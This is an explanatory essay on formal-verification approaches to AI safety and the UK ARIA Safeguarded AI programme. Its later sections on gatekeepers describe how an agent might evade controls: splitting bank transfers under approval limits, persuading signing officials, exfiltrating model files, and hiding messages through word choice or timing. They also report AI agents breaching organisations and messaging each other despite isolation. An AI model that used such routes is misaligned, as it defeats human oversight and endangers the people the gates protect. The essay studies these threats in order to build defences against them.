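If somebody attempts the proof but cannot finish it, that would suggest that the modelling takes too much work, whereas a picked lock after a finished proof would show that a particular assumption was false. Even if Goldhaber won, that would be only modest evidence that the lock was secure, because the win could rest on a single year of failed attempts to pick it. The Bramah company once offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick the lock in its London shop window. According to Amusing Planet's *The Invincible Bramah Lock* (2025), that lock stayed unpicked for 67 years. The American locksmith Alfred Hobbs opened it in 1851, after about 50 hours of work.

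### Is this the lock in the proof?

Andrew Dickson points out that even with a perfect proof, someone would still have to check that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. A DNA synthesiser's wires and transistors might differ from the design, for example, or somebody might have added a backdoor. To check, an inspector would need the full design and might have to take the machine apart down to its smallest components, and that access creates its own security risks. People who use an AI system over the internet have no machine to inspect. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems will always need intensive, continuous inspection.

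If the proof covers a range for every dimension of the lock, the inspector can use those ranges as a checklist. A lock with 30 parts, each with five important dimensions, needs only 150 measurements. But the inspector must also look for things that should not be there, such as an extra hole in the case, and check that the steel is as hard as the model assumes. A chip would be much harder to inspect because it has billions of components, most of them too small to see with an ordinary microscope.

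Ammann replies that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system. A program can reduce a design or software to a short fingerprint, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters the original. The verifier signs a statement that the proof applies to this hash. A chip inside the machine reports the hash of the code the machine is running, signed with a secret key that never leaves the chip, and a customer checks that the two hashes match. Ammann suggests that flexHEG, a proposal for building governance functions into AI hardware, could make this possible.

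Some of the technology exists. *AI Verification*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes hashing as a way for inspectors to monitor a system after a first inspection. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains that users can already check what code is running inside a protected area of some AI chips. It calls the current tools a patchwork and proposes extending them to whole data centres, with security cameras that reveal tampering.

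These methods are much better at identifying code than at identifying physical objects. A mechanical lock cannot compute a hash, and a thief could move a signed tag from one lock to another. Ammann accepts that people also have to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it senses tampering, so a machine that someone has opened can no longer authenticate itself.

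This protects a machine only from the moment the manufacturer seals it. If the factory put in a backdoor, the machine will still identify itself as genuine. To detect backdoors, customers would need somebody to watch the manufacturing or take finished machines apart. If one lock in ten has a backdoor, an inspector who dismantles 20 chosen at random from a large batch will find no backdoors about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20). If one in a thousand has a backdoor, the inspector will find none 98 per cent of the time. Inspectors enforcing an international halt would have the same trouble with AI chips.

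### Attacks below the model

An attacker may also exploit physics that the model omits, without altering the machine. Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. A program that repeatedly reads some rows of memory can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and change bits that it has no permission to touch. Google researchers used this attack, called Rowhammer, to take control of a Linux computer in 2015. A proof about the operating system would not have helped, because such proofs assume that memory keeps what the processor writes to it. Engineers would probably have to model the chip's electromagnetic and material behaviour to rule out the attack by proof.

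Omohundro concedes that proofs about software are enough only if an adversary is limited to the intended digital channels. He says that guarding against physical attacks requires models of the device and of a class of adversary that goes "beyond today's common practice". The saboteur in his steel beam example works at a level of physics below the one the engineer modeled.

He is still optimistic, because he thinks the deepest level that matters is already known. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary experience. To go beyond them, an adversary would need particle energies above about 10^11 electron volts, or gravity like that near a black hole. People reach such energies with machines like the 27-kilometre collider at CERN, so a designer could put limits on the time and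 energy such an attack would take.

A critic answered that engineers do not derive their models from those laws. They use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and run experiments to find out where each one works. Nobody could have used particle physics alone to predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. A proof about a lock needs sound models of friction, wear and vibration, each with a proven limit on its error, even if Omohundro is right about the fundamental laws.

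Ammann restricts Guaranteed Safe AI to systems that are not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This removes the most exotic attacks, but Rowhammer did not need a new principle. Chip designers already knew that neighbouring memory cells could disturb each other, but software developers had been working with a model that left this out.

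## The United Kingdom's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government has committed £59 million to testing whether formal world models can make AI safe. The money goes through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious and risky research. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its original goal was to show that a gatekeeper could work in the physical world, but within two years ARIA had set that goal aside and turned to software.

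David Dalrymple, the first author of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", designed the programme and was its first director. Nora Ammann helped him run it from the start and later took over.

### The plan of 2024

In *Safeguarded AI*, a public statement of aims that ARIA calls a thesis, Dalrymple (2024) started from the fact that testers can't try everything users will. He wanted a limit on the probability of an unsafe outcome that would hold for every plausible state of the system's surroundings.

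His gatekeeper would give existing AI models three jobs. Some would help experts write a world model and a specification, with people auditing every change. Others would search for proofs to give the verifier. A training process would then turn a powerful model into a controller that the proof methods could handle. One of his example specifications limits the extra harm that the controller may do:

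P(someone is harmed with the AI in control who would not be harmed if it did nothing) < 0.0001

ARIA divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications. The tools had to let experts in fields such as power grids write formal models without being mathematicians. ARIA planned to give £18 million for the machine learning to a single non-profit, which would train a controller with proven safety limits and show in simulation that it outperformed uncertified controllers. The application teams had to get an organisation to use such a system in its real operations.

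Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow domain by the end of the programme. The AI system had to perform better than existing operations and be more robust, and using it everywhere had to be worth billions of pounds. He suggested electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks.

He picked domains where he expected the model gap to be small. Scientists had to understand the subject in principle and be able to measure it, and small errors in the starting data could not make the predictions useless. Ideally, the only difficulty would be that "there's just a lot of moving parts". These criteria would exclude Ammann's test of whether a virus can enter a human cell, because much of the biology is unknown. Even complete success would therefore not have resolved the critics' hardest cases.

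### An agreement to use only guarded systems

Dalrymple also hoped the programme would make an international agreement possible. Under it, states would use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, until those systems could defend humanity against rogue AI. Unlike a halt, the agreement would let states continue developing powerful AI as long as they kept it behind gatekeepers. He thought states might agree if the restrictions lasted less than 15 years and the guarded systems delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI during that time.

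He based this on a simple game between two players, who each choose the guarded path or the unrestricted one. A player on the guarded path receives only a share *s* of AI's value for *T* years and all of it afterwards. Dalrymple discounts future gains at 5.33 per cent a year, so the guarded path is worth

α = *s*(1 − γ^*T*) + γ^*T*, with γ = 1/1.0533

as a fraction of what unrestricted AI is worth if it causes no accident.

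| Situation | Years of restriction | Share of value meanwhile | α | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people believed in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% | Deadlock |
| What they would believe after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% | Stag hunt |
| What would then be true | 10 | 17% | 66% | Stag hunt |

In a deadlock, neither player wants the agreement, while in a stag hunt, each does best by keeping it as long as the other does. Between 30 and 13 years, the model passes through a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would benefit from an agreement but each would benefit more by breaking it.

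Duration has the largest effect. In the second row, 51 of the 54 percentage points come from the years after the restriction ends. But the durations of 10 and 13 years are inputs to the model, and no project had shown either to be realistic. The result also depends on how likely unrestricted AI is to cause a catastrophe. The programme was supposed to supply the evidence that would move opinion from the first row to the second.

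### Balancing an electricity grid

Dalrymple lists real-time control of power supply first among energy applications. The small island grid below is invented, but it has the components he asked for.

The state of the grid consists of the demand, the output of the wind turbines and gas plants, the charge in a battery, and the frequency of the alternating current. The frequency should be 50 hertz. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls at a rate of

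50 × (demand − supply) / 2*K* hertz per second

where power is in megawatts and *K* is the energy stored in the spinning machines, here 10,000 megawatt-seconds. The specification requires the frequency to stay above 49.5 hertz without cutting off any customers.

Over the next half-hour, the model allows demand to be anywhere from 950 to 1,050 megawatts and wind power anywhere from 150 to 250. The AI controller proposes to run the gas plants at 820 megawatts in total, and the model also allows one plant supplying 100 of those megawatts to fail at any moment. In the worst case, demand is at its highest, wind is at its lowest and the plant fails, so the grid is short by 1,050 − 150 − 720 = 180 megawatts. Without the battery, the frequency would fall by 0.45 hertz a second and reach the limit in 1.1 seconds. The battery can supply 200 megawatts within half a second, so the frequency falls only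 to about 49.8 hertz and the plan passes this check.

The backup controller follows a fixed rule. It covers any shortage from the battery and starts a reserve gas plant, which takes 20 minutes to reach full power. In the worst case, the battery has to deliver 180 × 20/60 = 60 megawatt-hours before the reserve plant takes over, so the gatekeeper must reject any action that would leave less than that in the battery. If the AI proposes running the battery down to 40 megawatt-hours while prices are high, the gatekeeper rejects the action because the battery could cover the worst-case shortage for only 13 minutes. Dalrymple's plan included a backup of this kind and a runtime monitor.

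Existing methods can easily do all this, and grid operators already keep reserves on similar reasoning. The hard part is listing what can go wrong. On 9 August 2019, Britain's grid operator held enough reserve to cover the loss of the largest single source of power. After a lightning strike, a gas power station and an offshore wind farm failed almost together, and many small generators also disconnected. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and automatic switches cut off about a million customers. A proof that allowed for only one failure at a time would have been valid but useless that afternoon. If the island's model allows for two gas plants failing, the worst shortage becomes 280 megawatts. The battery can't cover that, so the operator has to buy a bigger one or keep more plants running.

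Dalrymple's example specification also needs changes to suit a grid. It gives no period for the limit of one in ten thousand. If the limit applied to each half-hour separately and the risk were always at that limit, the chance of at least one harmful failure in a year would be about 83 per cent, assuming independent failures. Comparing the AI with a controller that does nothing causes a worse problem. A grid with no controller soon blacks out, and the formula does not count anyone whom the blackout would have harmed anyway, so the AI could harm those people without breaking the rule. A sensible specification would compare the AI with the present human operators, which means modelling them as well.

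### What the application teams delivered

In April 2025, nine teams received money to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Oxford researchers lead two of the teams. Dalrymple had planned this first phase as preparation, in which the teams would find out what users needed and draft models by hand while others built the tools.

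The clearest published result comes from SAILS, a team led by the start-up HASH that studies the supply of medicines. According to ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses. It is now working with companies on AI products.

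This was the purpose of the first phase. The team needed dozens of interviews to learn how the processes run and where a guarantee would be worth having, which suggests how much work comes before any proof. ARIA's account includes no proof about a working supply chain and no AI system operating one behind a gatekeeper. Those would have had to come from a second phase for physical applications, which ARIA decided not to open. It is letting the first-phase projects finish and has considered extending a few that made exceptional progress.

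### The change of course

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work first. It had already paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals for the £18 million. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the teams. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), he said that every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. A special team to train models for the gatekeeper now seemed much less valuable to him, because AI companies would soon produce many of the same abilities anyway. ARIA's technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the agency cancelled the work.

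The £18 million went to the tools instead. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration became a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send data over the internet instead of dedicated wires. He gave two reasons for the new direction: the programme had to have an effect sooner because AI might change society sooner than he had assumed, and researchers get feedback much faster in information technology than in physical engineering. He also wanted tools that would help people oversee AI systems doing long research projects on their own.

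ARIA dropped the physical applications next and gave a different reason. They were meant to show a way of deploying AI that was much safer than giving the public a general chatbot. This plan assumed that developers might keep the most dangerous AI from becoming openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had disproved this. A gatekeeper controls only the AI system behind it. If anyone can obtain a similar system without a gatekeeper, a safe deployment in one company does little to protect everyone else.

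### The thesis of May 2026

Ammann was the programme's director by the time she set out the second thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. She wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would instead try to make society more resilient.

| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Wider aim | International agreement to keep powerful AI behind gatekeepers | Software and infrastructure that withstand attacks and failures |
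| AI models | £18 million to train special ones | Whatever AI companies release |
| First applications | Grids, supply chains, clinical trials, mobile networks | Cybersecurity |
| Physical systems | The main demonstration | Later, as the tools improve |

The tools are now meant for large groups of AI agents. Ammann describes a shared database in which agents store models, specifications and proofs, and which accepts a theorem only if a checker has approved its proof. For controllers that contain neural networks, she expects agents to look for certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system, somewhat like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number falls at every step until the system reaches its resting state, this shows that the system is stable without anyone having to trace each possible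 path.

As agents take over the proofs, people have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme therefore aims to help them, for example by showing an auditor unusual cases and hidden assumptions. Other teams are studying how people who would bear a risk could help decide how much of it is acceptable.

Ammann's list of possible domains includes operating-system kernels, compilers, medical devices, water treatment, grid control, climate and epidemics. She does not promise the same kind of guarantee for all of them. For physical systems, she keeps the combination of main controller, runtime monitor and backup. For scientific models, she says the aim is not to certify an AI system acting alone, and that researchers may have to check consistency instead of correctness.

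Checking that a model is consistent is very different from checking that it is accurate. The simplest epidemic model divides a population into people who can catch a disease, people who have it and people who have recovered. A program can check that the three groups always add up to the whole population and that everybody who recovers was first infected. The model predicts that about 58 per cent of people will eventually catch the disease if each early case infects 1.5 others, and about 94 per cent if each infects three. Both versions are consistent, and only measurements of the actual disease can show which is closer to the truth. Consistency checks would help anyone combining several scientific models, but they put no limit on *g*, the chance that the world leaves the model. The 2026 thesis contains a concession to the critics of Guaranteed Safe AI on this point.

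### The cybersecurity projects

In May 2026, ARIA invited proposals for verified, security-critical software. Ammann (2026) explained the urgency in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. AI models had reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful auditing. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair faults, but attackers can exploit each fault until every user has installed the repair. A proof can rule out a class of faults at once.

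Events have since supported her concern. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

ARIA has given eight projects a total of £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate red team attacks what they build. The call for these projects closed on 1 July, so they have had little time to produce results. ARIA has since opened a rolling call that offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team and has its next cut-off on 31 October 2026, according to *ARIA*, a funding notice from Innovate UK Business Connect. Even a team that started on that date could complete at most seven sprints before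 the programme ends.

If a person-year costs £150,000, £22 million pays for about 147 of them, enough to verify some 50,000 lines of code at the pace of the seL4 proof. Android has many millions of lines. The projects therefore depend on AI doing most of the proving, and there are signs that it can. Ammann reports that the developers of the theorem prover Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in nearly every computer. They then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. That specification fits into one sentence, but she warns that writing specifications and assumptions for real systems "remains genuinely hard". The American company Galois is using ARIA's money to build a benchmark that tests where AI's formal reasoning about code fails.

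Theoretical work on a common language for world models continues. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, and its August 2026 list shows 15 still active. The projects are supposed to produce a single definition of the language, about as long as a dissertation. That definition matters more to physical applications than any other part of the programme, because a single model of a grid has to combine continuous physics, sudden failures, uncertain weather and a neural network.

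### A retreat or a faster route

A critic could fairly call this a retreat from the physical world. ARIA set out to demonstrate a gatekeeper in a physical domain, then cancelled the funding call that might have produced one. The new projects are in computing, where formal methods had already succeeded by 2009. The cancellation is some evidence that none of the nine application teams was close to a convincing controller for a grid or a supply chain, because ARIA would probably have paid to finish one.

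But ARIA's reasons were that AI had advanced faster than Dalrymple expected and that dangerous AI was becoming openly available, not that the programme had failed to model something. Software was also the sensible choice for anyone who needed results quickly. AI saves the most work on tasks that are mostly proof, and a red team can test a firewall within weeks, whereas a new grid controller would need long trials before an operator trusted it with a city's power. The second thesis still includes physical systems, but sets no dates for them.

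This second explanation fits the record better, although it relies on the word of the people who ran the programme. ARIA stopped before the physical applications could succeed or fail, so the original plan is not vindicated and the critics' claim that the world is too hard to model remains untested. The programme is better evidence of priorities, because some of the approach's most committed supporters, with £59 million and a deadline three and a half years away, decided that software was where they could achieve something in time.

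A halt would change the conditions behind that decision by relieving the pressure to produce results before the next generation of AI arrived, though models that anyone can already download would remain available. A halt might also slow the new plan, because ARIA cancelled its own training work expecting AI companies to keep improving their models.

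## General-purpose agents among people: guarding only the most dangerous actions

A collision-avoidance system, a DNA synthesiser and a lock each do one job. Many worries about advanced AI concern general-purpose agents, programs that hold conversations, write and run code, and use the open internet to carry out whatever task a user sets. Such an agent can encounter any person, website or machine that is online, so nobody can list in advance everything it will encounter. Dalrymple and colleagues, who wrote partly with such systems in mind, warn that people should expect their interests to be marginalised if AI systems become much more intelligent than humans and do not share those interests. Specifying the right goal may not help, because a system trained with rewards might take control of the reward mechanism instead of doing what people want.

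### Modelling the reader of a message

Andrew Dickson, the critic who wrote about simulating a human body, gives misinformation as another example. To prove that a chatbot's reply will not mislead anyone, engineers would have to model what happens to the reply afterwards. The reader might post it on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the engineers can't know whose minds to model. A specification that banned false statements would also not be enough, because a genuine photograph of an old riot misleads people if somebody presents it as last night's.

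Designers of self-driving cars used a sound overapproximation to get around the difficulty of predicting other drivers, and one of Ammann's readers, who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis, challenged her to sketch one for human psychology. If the model lets a reader do anything physically possible after reading a message, it is sound, but the verifier has to block even a weather forecast because, under the model, it might lead to a murder. If the model assumes that no message can lead a reader to commit a serious crime, the verifier will pass the forecast, but it will also pass a message urging a disturbed reader to attack a neighbour. A useful model would fall between these two, with proven limits on what each kind of message can make people do, and nobody knows how to write it. The designers of self-driving cars could use traffic law to decide which behaviour to allow for, but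 there is no comparable rulebook for how people react to what they read.

Ammann largely accepts this, and in an interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* she ruled out verifiably safe chatbots. Her doubts about problems that depend on individual choices don't apply where the choices average out, as they often do on an electricity grid. If a million households each draw 1 kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt, and they behave independently, total demand is 1,000 megawatts with a standard deviation of only 1 megawatt. The operator doesn't need to know why any household is using power. But averages help little when one person can cause the harm. If a message reaches a million people and one in 100,000 acts on it, ten people will act, even if everyone else is sensible.

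Ben Goldhaber, interviewed with her, said only that the approach is not suitable for chatbots yet. He wants to start in narrow domains and expand as the tools improve, but he is very uncertain how far this can go.

Ammann says the approach is meant for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly, because they could model and exploit human psychology. Yet talking to people is one of the main things general-purpose systems do. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, and to the dangers of general AI when they argue that it is important, though he admits that different people often make the two arguments. His complaint is fair unless protecting a few narrow areas can contain a general system, as the approach's defenders claim.

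### A short list of guarded actions

They propose listing the outcomes that would count as catastrophes and finding, for each one, an action that somebody or something must take to bring it about, however the plan begins. A gatekeeper would then control that action, which avoids the need to predict people at all. Ammann described the general idea in the podcast interview as specifying what people really don't want to happen, obtaining quantitative guarantees against it, and letting a powerful AI system do as well as it can within those limits.

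The table gives some examples.

| Catastrophe | Action it seems to require | Possible gate |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Synthesising DNA | Machines that refuse dangerous orders |
| National blackout | Sending commands to grid equipment | A verified firewall that passes only commands within safe limits |
| Copies of a dangerous AI system running out of control | Moving the system's files out of a data centre | A limit on outgoing data |
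| Collapse of a large bank | Moving very large sums | Approval by two officials |

Most of these gates need not depend on who is asking or why. A synthesiser that refuses a dangerous order does so whether the order comes from an AI agent, a terrorist or an honest student the agent has deceived. The model can therefore leave out the conversation that led to the order. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest other early projects with the same advantage, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips that stop working outside a set area or after a set time.

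The limit on outgoing data shows how much a small model can achieve. If an AI system's files occupy a terabyte and the gate lets 10 gigabytes leave the data centre each day, copying them out would take at least 100 days, during which the owners could notice. This holds however clever the AI is, as long as the files can't be compressed and every connection passes through the gate.

This is a good answer to Dickson's claim that a safety proof has to include human minds. But instead of a claim about minds, it relies on the claim that every route to the catastrophe passes through a guarded action, which a proof about the gate cannot establish.

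### What ten gates would achieve

Suppose that engineers build ten gates and prove that each lets through a catastrophe with a probability of at most one in a million a year. Together they contribute at most

10 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100,000

a year. Suppose also that the routes without a gate carry a risk of 1 per cent a year. The total is then about 1.001 per cent, and the gates account for only about a thousandth of it. If engineers make every gate ten times better, the total falls to 1.0001 per cent. If somebody instead finds and closes an unguarded route that carries a tenth of the remaining risk, it falls to about 0.9 per cent.

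The gates are still worth building. If each of the ten routes carried a risk of 1 per cent before, and the routes were independent, the total would have been about 10.5 per cent, so the gates would have removed nine-tenths of it. But this assumes that the gates don't change the risk from unguarded routes. Somebody who fails to buy a dangerous DNA sequence may look for another weapon. If a tenth of the catastrophes that the gates prevent happen by an unguarded route instead, they add another percentage point, which doubles the remaining risk. A capable agent might be better than people at finding such a route.

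The figure of 1 per cent can't be proved, because it is an estimate of what everybody has overlooked. *A list of core AI safety problems*, which sets out a related plan, accepts that nobody will know enough about the world to prove that an unfortunate coincidence won't cause a catastrophe. It proposes proving limits on the probability of one instead. These limits are useful, but they apply only to the routes to catastrophe that are in the model.

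Aviation security shows how easily a list can leave something out. Before September 2001, airlines trained crews to cooperate with hijackers because they expected hijackers to land and negotiate. Airlines then fitted reinforced cockpit doors that lock from the inside, designed mainly to stop attackers in the cabin. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock his captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

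A gate can also fail because its model is wrong. The one-in-a-million figure is *b*, the limit inside the model, and *g*, the chance that the model is wrong, has to be added to it. If each gate has a one in 10,000 chance a year of working under a false assumption, the chance across all ten could reach 0.1 per cent a year, a hundred times the proven limit for the ten together.

Events in July 2026 illustrate a false assumption of this kind. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its AI models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. In the same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged messages. Neither case involved a formal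 guarantee, so the incidents don't count against any proof, but a proof that assumed the isolation would have given no protection.

### Harm made of harmless steps

A gate that checks one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. If a bank requires an official to approve every transfer above £10,000, an agent can move £990,000 without approval by sending a hundred transfers of £9,900. The bank can limit the daily total from each account, but the agent may then use a hundred accounts. Stopping that would require a record that the accounts have the same owner, which the bank may not have.

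The gatekeeper could solve a similar problem with the water tank. One six-minute filling was safe, but a second might bring the level to 120 litres and overflow the tank, so the gatekeeper checked the level before each filling and refused the second if the tank already held 90 litres. This works whenever the danger accumulates in something that people can measure. But an agent that finds out where an official's children go to school, hires a photographer and books a courier may be preparing to blackmail the official, and no instrument can measure how far the plan has got.

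Checking combinations of actions soon becomes impractical. A thousand permitted actions form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Several agents could also take one step each, or hire people who don't know about one another.

A gatekeeper doesn't need to recognise the early steps of a dangerous plan if the last step depends on a physical bottleneck it can guard. For example, an engineered pandemic would probably still require synthetic DNA, whatever the planners did beforehand. This approach doesn't work when there is no decisive last step. If many agents draft a government's policies, rank its job applicants and summarise the news for its ministers, officials could gradually lose control of the government without any single action that the gatekeeper could have refused.

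Ammann recognises that other systems interact with a guarded domain and that people work in it, so she wants the model to include uncertainty at the domain's boundary. As with the tank's inflow, more uncertainty means that the gatekeeper has to refuse more actions. For example, a bank that allowed for every possible link between accounts could make hardly any payments.

### People who act for the agent

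An agent that cannot get past a gate might persuade a person to help. A synthesiser that follows a fixed rule would still reject that person's order. But many gates depend on somebody's judgement, and an agent could try to persuade the people who decide, such as the two bank officials in the table or the committee that would sign new DNA sequences in Omohundro's scheme.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive AI is, with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. The researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other universities. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell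 participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics and prepared for hours.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
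| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The changes are relative to a chat about a neutral topic. The coached debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

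Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead mainly to the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart.

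The effects mostly faded. When the researchers recontacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about lasting changes of opinion, but an official who signs an order and later changes their mind cannot always withdraw it.

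The stakes in the experiments were low, and the participants were volunteers talking to strangers. A bank official who could lose their job or go to prison has much stronger reasons to refuse than a volunteer deciding what to do with a pound. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can now argue better in writing than skilled people can, but weak evidence that it could talk a trained official into breaking a rule.

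Designers of gates should still take the possibility into account. If one official in a thousand would give in to the agent's best argument, requiring two signatures reduces the agent's chance of success to one in a million only if the two officials decide independently. An argument that convinces one may convince the other for the same reason, and the agent may be able to choose which officials to approach.

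A gatekeeper can also limit the length and frequency of an AI's messages without a model of psychology. Engineers could prove that no message exceeds 50 words and that none arrives within 90 seconds of the previous one. But the experiments suggest that an AI under such limits would still argue about as well as a coached elite debater, and it could hold thousands of conversations at once.

### Answers that are correct and unique

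Ammann has proposed a much stricter limit on what an AI system can communicate, meant to prevent steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking text. If a long report contains 200 places where either of two words would do equally well, an AI system's choices can carry 200 bits of information, enough for a secret message of 25 ordinary characters to another AI system. A more capable system might use the same freedom to influence a reader in ways that nobody notices.

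Under Ammann's proposal, the gatekeeper accepts an answer only if it comes with a proof that it is correct and safe and a proof that no other answer is. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. Ammann would also consider a looser rule that allows several answers and limits the information in the choice. If there are *k* acceptable answers and the AI can also decline, the limit is log₂(*k* + 1) bits, or about 4.1 bits for 16 answers.

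Some tasks have a unique answer, such as adding numbers, factoring a whole number into primes, or answering a precise yes-or-no question. A rule can give other tasks a unique answer, for example by requiring the solution that comes first in alphabetical order. The AI then has to prove that its solution comes first, which may be much harder than finding a solution.

*Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) studies which problems allow this. In its setting, a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a checker that has limited computing power. Each problem has one designated solution, and even a dishonest prover must have only a small probability of making the checker accept any other. These requirements are very close to Ammann's rule.

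One problem they found a method for is matching two networks that are identical except for the labels on their points. There may be many correct matchings, as with two rings of six points, which can be matched in 12 ways. The prover can convince the checker in a few exchanges that a particular matching comes first in order.

The result is less encouraging for NP-complete problems, which include many scheduling and design problems. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if any of these had such a proof with a fixed number of exchanges, a widely believed conjecture about the difficulty of computation would be false. Longer exchanges would work in principle, but they need a prover with enormous computing power. For some easier problems, *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) describes methods for confirming the designated answer much faster than the best known way of finding it.

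Even when a question has only one correct answer, the AI can send information in other ways. It may be able to choose among many valid proofs of that answer, so the gatekeeper has to check the proof and keep it from human readers. If a user can distinguish 1,024 delays before an answer appears, the timing carries another 10 bits, so the gatekeeper should release answers at fixed times. Even at one bit per answer, the AI could send up to 1,000 bits over 1,000 questions.

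One participant in the discussion of Ammann's article suggested an answer to the challenge about psychology. The model would assume that no message of fewer than *N* bits can subvert a person, and people would use the AI at most *N* times. This at least has the form of an overapproximation, but the participant admitted that nobody knows a good value for *N*. The right value probably also depends on time, since 1,000 hostile bits in a minute may be more dangerous than 1,000 in a year.

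The persuasion experiments give a very rough idea of scale. The AI that had to write at human speed moved opinions by nearly 10 points, and it sent about 350 words in a typical conversation. English text carries about one bit per letter, so that is around 2,000 bits. *N* would have to be well below 2,000 to prevent even that much persuasion. Subverting somebody might take much more information than changing an opinion, or much less if the AI knew the person well.

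The rule also doesn't block dangerous answers. If the only correct answer to a question is a weapon design, the user gets the design. The specification would have to exclude such answers, so somebody would again have to list them.

Most of what people want from a general-purpose agent has no unique answer. There are countless good letters, business plans and pieces of advice, and if one program meets a specification, infinitely many others do too. The reader who challenged Ammann about psychology also asked how much economically valuable work would remain if people used AI only where they could prove both correctness and uniqueness. Her article gives no estimate, but the share is probably small.

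### Competing with unrestricted agents

If restricted systems can do much less, companies will be tempted to use unrestricted ones. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that software that people can specify and verify won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. Another critic thought that requiring a proof for every potentially dangerous use would make AI "cripplingly uncompetitive", even after a massive effort to improve verification.

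Hatfield-Dodds also argues that restricted tools don't stay restricted. A few lines of code can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which commands a robot should run next and sending those commands to the robot.

Omohundro replies that people can keep using machine learning. He thinks an AI system that takes formal problems and returns solutions with proofs can solve any problem people want solved, without having goals of its own. He agrees that tools are easy to turn into agents, and sees this as a reason to build gatekeepers. His claim about "any problem" is too strong, because someone must first state each problem formally, and few people could formally state what makes a business plan good.

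His point about gatekeepers is more convincing, at least for gates on machines. An agent made from a tool and a loop still cannot get a dangerous order past a synthesiser that checks it. A company gains no advantage there by using an unrestricted agent, because the machine applies the same rule to everyone. The objection about competition is therefore much stronger against general limits on what an AI system may say or do, such as the unique-answer rule, than against gates on a few physical actions. Ammann accepts that cautious limits leave some benefits unused, but she expects people to get better at drawing the limits, provided they survive long enough to learn.

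During a halt, no new, more capable models would widen the gap between restricted and unrestricted systems. Suppose a restricted system now produces 60 per cent of the value of an unrestricted one. If the value of unrestricted systems doubles every year while that of restricted systems grows by half, the figure falls to about 25 per cent in three years. If the value of unrestricted systems stays the same, restricted ones can catch up where the task allows it.

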